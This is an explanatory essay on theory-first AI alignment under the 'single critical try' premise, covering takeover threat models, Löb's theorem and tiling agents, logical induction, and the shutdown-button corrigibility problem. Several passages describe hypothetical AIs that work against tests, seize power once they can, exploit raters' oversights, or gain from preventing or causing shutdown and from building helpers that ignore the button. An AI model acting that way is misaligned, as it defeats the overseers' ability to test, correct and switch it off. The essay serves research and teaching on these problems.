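# Theory-first and proof-based AI alignment under a single critical try

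## What a single critical try means and why it favours theory

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend, even when nobody can stop it. Some researchers think people will get only one real attempt at this, because the first time AI systems are able to take over or destroy humanity, a bad enough failure would leave nobody in a position to try again. That first occasion is the critical try, and the claim that alignment has to succeed there is the single-try premise. Some who accept the premise conclude that safety has to rest on theory worked out beforehand, since trial and error is unavailable when it matters most.

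The worry has a lot to do with how engineers now build AI. They set up a network with billions of numerical weights rather than writing rules for the system to follow. An automatic procedure then repeatedly gives the network examples or tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights towards higher scores. The developers end up with a very long list of numbers and a record of how the system behaved on the inputs they tried, but mostly they cannot say why it behaved that way.

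Such a record is a good guide to new situations only if they resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it. For example, a vision system trained on daylight photographs may fail at night. Its developers can then collect night photographs and retrain it, but they would have no chance to make such a correction after a failure at the critical try.

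### The premise

The best-known statement of the premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2022 he posted *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which lists reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to kill everyone. The third reads in part: "We need to get alignment right on the 'first critical try'". He granted that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but argued that once they run systems strong enough to kill everybody, they can no longer learn from a sufficiently bad error. He put most of the danger down to this. If people could go back four years each time an AI destroyed everything, he wrote, they would find out within a century which ideas work. He would have settled for an AI that carried out one decisive task with a less than even chance of killing more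 than a billion people.

A "dangerous level of intelligence" is hard to locate. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the funder Open Philanthropy, instead defined the critical try by power, as the first point where AIs have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. Until then people are safe because a takeover would fail, but afterwards they are safe only if the AIs choose not to attempt one.

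One AI or several could have this advantage. One AI might be able to take over alone, and Carlsmith thought that people could and should prevent this by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to any one AI. A group of AIs might also be able to take over together. This is harder to rule out because people will probably rely on some powerful AIs to restrain others (stopping a superintelligent hacker may require a superintelligent defender), and the AIs doing the restraining could join the rest. He also described AIs that seize power separately, without any agreement, in numbers too large for people to contain. People have little chance to respond if this happens within days, but if it takes years they have time to deal with one escape before the next.

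Developers may not recognise the critical try when it comes, because an AI's chance of a successful takeover would probably rise gradually from one generation of systems to the next, with no obvious threshold. Developers who get through the first critical try will face others as they build stronger systems.

A critical try is alarming only if there is also reason to think failure fairly likely. Carlsmith pointed out that someone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try with respect to poison, but poison is so unlikely that there is little reason to worry. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) looked for a reason to expect failure in the limits of testing. Developers can train and test an AI only on safe inputs, where it has no real option to take over, but they need it to behave well on dangerous inputs, where it does have one. He called this "generalization without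 room for mistakes".

It might still be possible to infer from safe tests how an AI will behave in dangerous situations. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. Several things make this inference harder with AI. Evaluators may misjudge complicated behaviour, and developers may fail to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it. Training cannot cover some situations, such as tasks that take many months or a world in which somebody has cured cancer. The AI may work against the tests, and its internal reasoning is hard to read. A more capable AI also has dangerous options in more situations, so fewer tests are safe as the need for them grows. If an AI is good enough at manipulation, even an ordinary conversation could give it a dangerous option.

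### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky returned to the premise in May 2026, complaining that people at AI companies and in AI safety kept mishearing it as a claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier systems. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) restates the premise through three historical cases. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far beyond human ability. The *Resources for Chapter 10* page for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, defines aligning an ASI as getting useful work from it reliably and without causing a catastrophe.

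The first case is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had foreseen problems of this general kind and, because nobody could repair the lander in person, had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update that changed how far the battery would discharge. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive nothing further, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a repair channel reduces the problem of distance but does not remove it, since a fault in the channel itself leaves engineers where they would have been without one. Plans to correct a powerful AI after its release have the same weakness, because they work only while the means of correction still work.

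Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, left Earth in September 1992 and flew for 330 days. NASA lost contact three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, ground-testing facilities and, for practical purposes, exact knowledge of the physics. But no test on Earth reproduced eleven months of leaking in zero gravity. A statistical guarantee from tests would not have helped either, because such guarantees assume that the tested cases and the real one come from the same distribution.

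In the third case, past experience misled the planners. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts that would have served it well in the First World War. Its generals left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through faster than that, under air cover, and France fell. Yudkowsky uses the war to answer a common reply to the premise, that developers will have many small failures to learn from. France could lose any number of skirmishes and fight on, but after losing the war it had no chance to extend the forts and fight 1940 again.

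An author picked these three failures to make his point, so they don't establish a failure rate. Viking 1 had worked for six years before it was lost, and Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a complicated project that people got right the first time, after learning enough in settings with lower stakes. The cases are better evidence for the narrower claim that serious people with relevant experience and many recoverable steps behind them can still face a project that allows no recovery as a whole. Yudkowsky goes further, claiming that the change from harmless AIs to superintelligence will be much larger than the change from a test chamber to space, and that NASA understood conditions in space far better than anyone understands what happens inside today's AIs. The second claim is hard to dispute, but he asserts the size of the change more than he measures it, and commenters on the post replied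 that the real disagreement is over how much carries over.

### From the premise to theory

The route from a single critical try to a preference for theory has four steps:

1. A bad enough failure at the critical try is final, so nobody can learn from it.
2. Every test that people can be sure to survive involves systems too weak to take over, or settings in which they could not.
3. The conditions of those tests differ from the dangerous ones, partly because the tests are safe.
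4. Good test results therefore do not settle what will happen at the critical try, and confidence has to come from knowing why a method works.

The argument depends most on the third step. Developers can test a vision system on photographs taken at night, and nightfall doesn't depend on whether the system has been tested. A powerful AI, however, may take into account whatever makes a test survivable. If it reasons correctly about a safe test, it will conclude that a takeover would fail. Yudkowsky compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion, when the person may know that only the billion is worth stealing. A better test narrows the gap between testing and real use but cannot close it, because people can't be sure of surviving a test in which the AI really could take over.

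Stronger systems can differ from weaker ones without any cunning on the AI's part, because some problems may not arise in weaker systems. Inner alignment is the problem of whether a trained system ends up with the goals its training was supposed to give it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that developers had certainly met this problem and had begun to find ways of reducing it. But he did not think they had yet met the reasons for expecting it to be hard. If he was right, success with the models of that time was weak evidence about later ones.

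Trial and error can also break down without any leap in ability. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and change it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) examines what happens when they can't see what goes wrong. In a hypothetical example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop reporting errors, and the software now fails silently. Wentworth saw the same flaw in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate an AI's outputs and the AI is trained to produce outputs that earn high ratings. This removes faults that raters notice but favours faults they regularly overlook, even when the AI is not capable enough to deceive anyone on purpose. Wentworth also gives leaded petrol as an example of a fault that was simply slow to appear. Engines ran better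 on it, and a test that revealed the harm to people would have had to run for decades on a large scale.

Wentworth concluded from this that researchers who want to improve the odds should prepare mostly for cases where trial and error fails, because where it works, people will probably fix the problems and survive. This argument for looking beyond experiments would hold even if there were no single decisive moment, but it assumes that researchers can't do much about which case they are in. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, a post from March 2026, rejects that assumption and calls for work on making the world one where trial and error works.

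In the fourth step, "knowing why" means having a theory, an account of how a thing works that is good enough to predict its behaviour in conditions nobody has tried. Yudkowsky imagines asking an aerospace engineer to build a highly contagious virus that reverses ageing, using the careful procedures NASA uses for space probes. The engineer would refuse, because those procedures start from a design that should work according to established science, for reasons people understand. The enormous labour of checking is then spent making the design work in practice. Nobody has such a design for the virus, so there is nothing to check. A theory does not have to be mathematical, although the two research programmes betting most heavily on theory are.

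### The arithmetic of tries

A small calculation brings out how much the number of tries matters. Let p be the chance that a single try succeeds, and suppose that people survive their failures and that the tries are independent. All k tries fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Number of tries | Chance of success at p = 0.1 | Chance of success at p = 0.3 |
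|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.995 | above 0.9999 |

With one try, raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the chance of success. With 20 tries, the same improvement raises it from 0.88 to 0.999. A team that learned nothing but made 30 more tries at p = 0.1 would reach 0.995, which is about as good. A great deal of technology was developed this way, because repeated tries can substitute for understanding when failures do little damage. When k is fixed at 1, a team can improve its chances only by raising p.

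Understanding is sometimes worth less with one try than with many. If it raises p, the chance that a try succeeds, from 0.01 to 0.03, the gain with a single try is two percentage points. With 20 tries, the chance of at least one success rises by 27 points, from 0.18 to 0.46. But a single try removes the option of leaving p alone and trying again.

The formula also understates the disadvantage of having only one try, because it leaves out what engineers learn from failure. Suppose p starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 after each failed attempt. The chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is then 0.68, compared with 0.41 if p stays at 0.1.

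Each further critical try lowers the chance of overall success. One success in k tries is enough when failures are survivable, but critical tries must all succeed, and the chance that m independent ones do is p^m. For three tries, that chance is 0.73 at p = 0.9 and less than 0.03 at p = 0.3. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a first success would be evidence that the method is sound, as Carlsmith notes, and the aligned AI could help people align the next one. Nobody knows the true value of p, so these figures only illustrate how the chance of success depends on p and m.

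### What the arithmetic leaves open

Both theory and experiments on weaker systems can raise p. If a year of theoretical work would raise p from 0.10 to 0.15 and a year of experiments would raise it to 0.20, the single-try premise would be a strong reason to run the experiments. Favouring theory requires the further claim that theory carries over to the critical try better than experimental results do. Carlsmith explicitly separates these claims, distinguishing between needing to get something right the first time and being unable to learn enough beforehand from similar cases with lower stakes.

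The added claim has decent support. An experiment shows that a method worked under certain conditions, but by itself it does not show which of those conditions mattered. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict which changes will break the method. For example, a few simple laws of physics that scientists worked out on Earth also hold on Mars, and engineers used them to get Mars Observer to within three days of entering orbit there. Yudkowsky's contrasting example is medieval alchemists, who had plenty of observations and working recipes but could not predict which new recipes would succeed.

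Yet Mars Observer is an awkward case for anyone who wants to rely on theory. Its builders had about as good a theory as engineers ever get, and they still lost the probe because of a valve. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues more generally that experimenters and theorists both work on stand-ins for the real problem. Experimenters study weaker AI, while theorists study a superintelligence they imagine using a picture of the world drawn from observations that include no superintelligence. Good theories can also fail outside the range where people have checked them. Newton's law of gravity did not quite fit the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to save the law, but the discrepancy remained until Einstein replaced the theory.

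Nuclear weapons provide examples of both a correct prediction and a wrong one. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, the physicist Hans Bethe correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. That test was a critical try in the full sense. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, the first full-scale American test of a thermonuclear weapon, expected a blast of 6 megatons. The blast was 15 megatons, as *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Both calculations came from the same field and much the same scientific culture.

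So the added claim holds only when the theory relies on something that stays the same between the cases people can study and the cases they want to predict. The laws of physics carry over to Mars because the molecules there are the same. A theory of AI would need something equally constant between the systems people can study and the ones they fear. The case for theory is about as strong as the case that such a thing exists and that people can find it.

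### Two answers

Researchers who favour theory disagree about what it should describe. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into what goals, reasoning, trust and self-modification are in an agent that is part of its world. Its researchers hope to understand capable minds in general before anyone builds a dangerous one, so that their results will also apply to agents much stronger than any that exist. MIRI did much of the early work, though Yudkowsky denies that its aim was ever to prove an AI safe.

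Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for checking what an AI does while leaving its mind largely unexplained. The AI may act only with a proof that harm stays below a stated bound. Its designers need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces or checks the proof that the specification holds in the world model. How the AI arrived at its plan does not matter if the proof is valid and the world model is accurate.

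Results from the two programmes could therefore fail to carry over for different reasons. Agent foundations studies idealised agents, and its results may not apply to the learned systems that companies train. In guaranteed-safe AI, a proof is about a world model, which may not match the world. For example, engineers could have validly proved that Mars Observer would reach orbit if their model assumed that the valves did not leak.

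## Agent foundations and what it has proved

Agent foundations started from basic questions that nobody knew how to answer, even for very simple imaginary agents. If an AI can rewrite its own program, when will it keep the properties its designers gave it? How confident should it be about the result of a calculation it has not had time to finish? What goal would make it let its designers switch it off? From about 2013, researchers at MIRI and a few outside it stated several of these questions mathematically. They proved some of the results they hoped for, usually about agents that nobody could build.

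### The case for understanding agents first

Yudkowsky made the case in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that MIRI published in 2018. In its world, people have aeroplanes but don't know how the planets move. Beth, of the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", tells the sceptical Alfonso that nobody knows how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Pointing the nose at the Moon fails, and so does pointing it at where the Moon will be. Her institute therefore studies how an ideal cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth could fire a ball that circles the planet indefinitely.

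Alfonso objects that no real rocket will be fired from a cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so people who can't solve it are far from being able to get there. A simple problem also lets researchers catch each other's mistakes, because they can work out exactly what a proposal implies. When an inventor instead brings her a flowchart full of gears and rudders and she explains what will go wrong, he can just reply that his rocket won't do that.

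Much of the dialogue's force depends on readers knowing that the cannonball problem leads to Newton's mechanics, which Beth doesn't know. She admits that the problem may not matter, and that nobody can tell beforehand which questions will matter. A reply, *An Extended Rocket Alignment Analogy*, accepts that Newton's mechanics would have helped a first Moon mission but adds that engineers had many other problems to solve, several at least as hard.

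Wentworth gives a different argument in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He starts from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure of what people want stops being a good measure once someone optimises hard for it. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel. Training an AI on people's ratings has the same weakness, because it favours whatever faults the raters overlook. Wentworth imagines a powerful optimiser taking this to the extreme and producing a world that looks wonderful to the raters but is only a facade.

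Wentworth does not think every measure has to fail. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, and they make sure the leak has zero correlation with those signals. An eavesdropper may still learn something. For example, if a signal X takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and the device leaks X², the correlation is zero, yet the leak reveals whether X was 0. Mutual information, from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures everything that one signal reveals about another. Here it is 0.92 bits, out of the 1.58 bits in X. If the engineers reduce the mutual information to zero, the eavesdropper will learn nothing, however clever he is. Wentworth calls a formulation that holds up under this kind of pressure a "True Name". He wants True Names for goals, optimisation and abstraction, among other things, so that people could inspect a trained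 system and find out what it is aiming for.

In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, a reader objected that nobody can confirm that a real device has exactly zero mutual information. Wentworth answered that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every possible option, the option with the best proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best option, since the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. The damage comes from proxies that are accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in some unfamiliar case that only a strong optimiser would find. Such a proxy can pass safe tests and then fail on the critical try.

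Mutual information shows that some intuitive ideas have a formulation of this quality. Nobody knows whether "human values" has one, and Wentworth adds "insofar as such a thing exists" when he raises it. He also grants that people made good nails, and used a cipher nobody could break, before they had theories of markets or secrecy. But they also got markets and encryption wrong many times, often disastrously, which was tolerable because they had more tries.

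### Self-trust and Löb's theorem

A safety property is of little use if an AI drops it the first time it rewrites itself. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who worked on this problem at MIRI, describes it in terms of a predecessor agent that can modify a successor. The two are usually the same agent at different times. A set of properties "tiles" if, when both agents have it, the predecessor will not choose any modification that removes it. Demski thinks harmful self-modification results mainly from a lack of self-trust. An agent that expects its later self to decide badly has a reason to change how that self decides.

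Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent acts only when it has a proof, in a formal theory T, that the action will achieve its goal. T is a fixed set of axioms and rules that covers arithmetic and describes the agent's surroundings. The notation □φ means "T contains a proof of φ". In the paper, a parent agent is considering whether to build a child that works the same way.

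1. The child will take an action b only if it finds a proof in T that b leads to the goal G.
2. The parent can read the child's program, so it can prove that if the child does b, then □(b → G).
3. To approve the child, the parent has to prove that the child's actions really will lead to G. It therefore has to get from □(b → G) to b → G.
4. It cannot do this by checking the child's proofs one at a time, because the reason for building a more capable child is that it will find proofs the parent hasn't found. The parent needs a general rule, □φ → φ, for every statement φ the child might prove.

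The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that rules this out. If T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A theory with the general rule would therefore prove every statement, including false ones such as 0 = 1.

The theorem looks strange at first, but its proof is short. The proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself and amounts to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Logicians can construct such a sentence using a method developed by Kurt Gödel.

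1. Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", and it also proves that it proves ψ. Putting the two together, T proves φ. All this reasoning can take place inside T, which gives □ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, T also proves □φ → φ. So it proves □ψ → φ.
3. But □ψ → φ is what ψ amounts to, so T has proved ψ.
4. Since T has proved ψ, it can prove □ψ. With □ψ → φ from the second step, it proves φ.

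T may still be entirely reliable, the child may be safe, and the parent may be right to build it, but the parent cannot prove this by the standard it applies to all its other actions.

The repairs that researchers tried all have drawbacks. One repair is to give the parent a stronger theory than the child. In a sequence of theories starting from T₀, each Tₙ₊₁ contains everything in Tₙ plus the rule that whatever Tₙ proves is true. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because no theory in the sequence asserts its own soundness. An agent that uses T₅ can then approve a child that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃, but an agent that uses T₀ cannot approve any child. Each generation reasons from weaker axioms than the one before, which is the opposite of what people expect from self-improvement.

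Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered a theory with an unspecified whole number κ, in which approving a successor lowers κ by one. All generations can then share the same theory, but the agent can pursue only goals of the form "nothing goes wrong for the next κ steps", and it never learns what κ is.

A more promising way out is to give up proof as the standard for action. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent that reasons with probabilities, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). Such an agent only has to expect that its successor will do well, not prove it. Armstrong did not show that the agent would choose not to modify itself, but Demski and colleagues later supplied basic results of that sort.

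Their agent uses updateless decision theory. It does not decide afresh after each observation. It picks the best overall policy, a rule saying what to do after every possible observation, and judges policies by the beliefs it had at the start. Their main theorem says that when such an agent observes o, no self-modifying action m has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action a:

E[u | it does m after o] ≤ max over a of E[u | it does a after o].

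The inequality allows ties, so an agent might still modify itself when it expects to lose nothing by doing so. The theorem also applies whether or not the agent's goals are good, so an agent with terrible goals would keep them just as reliably. And it assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no physical machine does. A builder therefore cannot apply the theorem to a real system, but the results since 2013 give some guidance. A builder should not ask an AI to prove its successors safe in its own logic, and should look carefully at anything that would make the AI expect its later decisions to be worse than its present ones.

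### Logical induction

Logical omniscience is an old problem for probability theory. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of the statement it follows from, so a reasoner that obeyed them would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating it. An AI that reasons about its own program, or a successor's, is uncertain in the same way that people are uncertain about the digit, and standard probability theory has no account of how it should reason.

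Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a 75% chance. Every day a slow theorem prover outputs more theorems, and the reasoner sets new prices for all sentences. Traders can buy and sell at those prices. A trader is any computer program that works out its orders for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

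A trader's shares in unsettled sentences have no definite value on day n, so its net worth is calculated under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems published by then. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all these assignments, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

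The other properties of a logical inductor follow from the criterion, and the proofs usually describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed. Suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could keep buying shares at 40 and selling them at 60, so in a logical inductor every price has to settle down. Similarly, if the prices of a sentence and its negation added up to much less than a dollar, a trader could buy both and be sure of a profit without knowing what the sentence means. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, explains that if an efficient method can find a pattern in logic, a trader can use the method to make money, so the prices have to come to reflect the pattern.

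A logical inductor often prices theorems accurately before they are proved. If an efficient program can list theorems, one per day, then the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows, even if the prover takes far longer to reach that theorem. When there is no pattern to find, the prices come to match the frequency with which such claims are true. For example, if no efficient method predicts the late digits of π, the inductor ends up giving about 10% to the claim that a given late digit is a 7.

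An inductor can also have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, whereas older approaches ran into paradox here. For example, a sentence χ might state that the price of χ today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and sellers profit. If traders switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, the market has no price at which it can settle. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

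"Logical Induction" also gives an algorithm and proves that it meets the criterion. The algorithm numbers all efficient traders and runs each one with budgets of 1, 2, 3 dollars and so on, cutting back any order that might exceed the budget. Trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b) in a combined "trading firm". Since a trader can't lose more than its budget, the firm can lose at most the sum of b × 2^(−k−b), which is 2 dollars. Each day a second procedure finds prices at which the firm's orders can gain almost nothing. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, but these prices prevent that.

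Garrabrant and colleagues state that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". The algorithm has to simulate an ever longer list of programs every day, and it does not choose which questions are worth thinking about. A deeper limit applies to every logical inductor, however efficient. No general method can calculate the day after which a theorem's price stays above any given threshold below a dollar, such as 99 cents. If such a method existed, someone could use it to decide whether any given sentence has a proof. They would search for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever below a threshold after the day by which a theorem's price should have risen above it. The price of a sentence without a proof settles below a dollar, so one of the two searches would always end. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no method can decide whether any given sentence has a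 proof.

An engineer facing a single critical try needs to know how good a logical inductor's beliefs are on a particular day. The theorems describe where those beliefs end up, which leaves a serious gap. A logical inductor would still meet the criterion if its prices on the first billion days were random numbers, because no finite stretch of bad prices gives a trader unlimited profit.

In theoretical work, economists and designers of AI models can use a logical inductor where they used to assume a reasoner who knows all of logic. No computer can run Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, but its basic approach of consulting many predictors and rewarding the accurate ones is common in practical machine learning. Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical induction with Solomonoff's theory, and they hoped that engineers would find similar shortcuts for reasoning about programs. Of the main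 results in agent foundations, logical induction comes closest to fully answering its original question.

### The shutdown button

An agent that pursues almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates with its designers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied a very small version of the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015) but did not solve it.

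In their model, the agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have written a normal utility function, which scores how well the agent does its job, and a shutdown utility function, which scores how well it shuts down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down if they press the button, doesn't prevent or cause a press, and builds only successors and helpers that also obey the button. Otherwise, the agent should do its normal job.

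The obvious combination uses the normal function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. If the agent expects a score of 10 in the first case and 2 in the second, it would gain by hiding the button. If the programmers raise the shutdown scores so that it expects 20 from shutdown, it will try to get someone to press the button. Even if they found values that balanced exactly, the balance would shift with every new circumstance.

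Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, makes the correction automatic. Let N(a) be the normal score the agent expects after action a if nobody presses the button, and S(a) the shutdown score it expects if somebody does. After a press, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a compensation of N(a) − S(a). If q is the chance of a press, its expected utility is

(1 − q) × N(a) + q × (S(a) + N(a) − S(a)) = N(a).

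The chance q has dropped out, so the agent cannot gain merely by making a press more or less likely. If a press comes, shutting down is still its best option, because the compensation is fixed by then.

Yet the formula makes the agent plan as if the button did not matter. If a messenger carrying the programmers' order is standing in the agent's way, the agent has no incentive to stop the order, but it has no incentive to spare the messenger either. For the same reason, it will not use any resources to keep the button working. When it builds helpers to do its normal job, it will build ones that ignore the button if they take slightly fewer resources. So the condition about successors fails, which may matter most for a system able to rewrite itself.

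The formula has another flaw, because it defines N(a) as the expected score given that nobody presses the button. Suppose a project has an even chance of a setback, and the normal score is 10 without a setback and 2 with one. The agent ordinarily expects 6. But if it arranges for the programmers to press the button whenever there is a setback, the cases without a press are all cases without a setback, and N(a) rises to 10. The agent therefore still has a reason to cause a press. The programmers can fix this by defining N(a) as the score the agent would expect if something outside its control had disabled the button, which makes the agent fully indifferent to the messenger and the helpers.

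This work gives builders a useful list of conditions and a warning that a method can meet some of them while breaking others unnoticed. It does not give them a utility function to copy. The model also assumes, generously, that programmers can write utility functions at all and that the agent will maximise exactly what they wrote.

### The map of what is open

By 2018 the separate problems had begun to look like parts of one difficulty. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it by contrasting real agents with those of standard theory. An agent in standard theory is like someone playing a video game, who sits outside the game, affects it only through the controller and can in principle know its rules completely. A real agent, such as a robot, is part of the world it acts in. It has to fit its model of the whole world into a small part of that world, it can change its own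 machinery by accident or on purpose, and it is built from parts that may work against each other.

Demski and Garrabrant call their work an informal survey of obstacles, and it proves no new theorem. One area they cover is decision-making, where a puzzle about two banknotes illustrates the difficulty. An agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and it decides by searching for proofs about what would follow from each choice. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 note I get $5, and if I take the $10 note I get nothing". If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5 note. P would then be true, since its first half is correct and the condition in its second half is false. The agent can read its own program, so it can prove this implication, □P → P (if P is provable, then P is true). By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P, and if it finds that proof first, it takes the $5.

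The agent's logic was valid, but it went wrong because "what would happen if I did the other thing" has no clear meaning for an agent that can predict itself. Someone playing a game from the outside doesn't have this problem, because the game's rules don't determine what the player will do.

A second area is how an agent can model a world larger than itself. Most guarantees in learning theory assume that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers, but an agent cannot hold a complete hypothesis about a world that contains it. The third area is delegation, where one agent has to rely on another that may be more capable. It includes the tiling problem, corrigibility and Goodhart's law. The last area concerns an agent's own parts. A search process inside an agent may produce something with its own goals, which is the general form of the inner alignment problem.

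### What the mathematics was for

In a footnote to his 2026 essay on the single try, Yudkowsky angrily denies that MIRI's early programme was an attempt to prove mathematically that an AI is safe, as critics have often described it. He writes that proving AI safe "is not a kind of thing that math can do in principle" and that MIRI knew this from the start. He also denies that anyone planned to build an AI out of the mathematics in the papers. He says people sometimes think mathematically for other reasons, but declines to explain them again.

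The older documents mostly support him. In the rocket dialogue, published eight years before the essay, Alfonso accuses Beth of wanting mathematical reassurance where none is available. She replies that nobody can obtain "a mathematical assurance of any physical proposition", and that her institute is trying to raise the chance of reaching the Moon above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, has three main parts. The second is on error-tolerant designs, which people who expected to prove their AI safe would have had little reason to include.

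Still, the misreading is understandable. Soares and Fallenstein titled the first part of their agenda "Highly Reliable Agent Designs", and the agents in the tiling papers do nothing without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in tools for "novel statistical guarantees" where such guarantees are hard to get. But they had an indirect guarantee in mind. Engineers would build a practical system from approximations, and would find it easier to make the system reliable if they could relate the approximations to an ideal algorithm they understood.

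It is hard to say how far MIRI got if its aim was to become less confused. Readers can check whether a proof is valid, but there is no agreed test for whether researchers have cleared up a confusion that mattered. The strongest evidence in MIRI's favour is probably its work on the shutdown problem. "Corrigibility" (2015) shows why several obvious ways to make an AI accept being switched off don't work, which is useful to the many people who first assume this is easy. The paper makes the problem clearer but does not solve it.

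### Who continues the work

MIRI has since closed its agent foundations team, and small groups and individuals now carry on the research. Wentworth and David Lorell study when two minds can share a concept. In a 2025 paper on what they call natural latents, they considered two agents that make the same predictions about what they can observe but think in different terms, and gave conditions that guarantee one agent's concept can be translated into the other's. Roughly, the concept has to account for everything the parts of a system have in common, and one must be able to determine it from the system even when some parts are missing. The temperature of a gas is a good example, because distant regions have little else in common and a thermometer in any of them will show it. The theorems still hold approximately when the conditions are only approximately met. They could eventually help people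 find their own concepts inside an AI, provided that the AI's predictions match theirs and that the concepts people care about meet the conditions.

Vanessa Kosoy studies agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world. In the approach she developed with Alexander Appel, a hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses the policy that does best in the worst case the set allows. Appel and Kosoy (2025) proved limits on how much such an agent loses while learning, compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. These are finite-time guarantees, which logical induction lacks, but they did not address whether any computer could run the method fast enough.

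Alex Altair, who leads the research group Dovetail, asks what a system's behaviour implies about its internal structure. In particular, he asks whether a system that reliably steers many different environments towards the same outcome must contain something like a goal and a model of its surroundings. A giant lookup table could behave the same way without either, so a theorem would have to limit the system's size or something similar. Altair set out a formal version of the question in 2024, but the work is so far more a research programme than a result.

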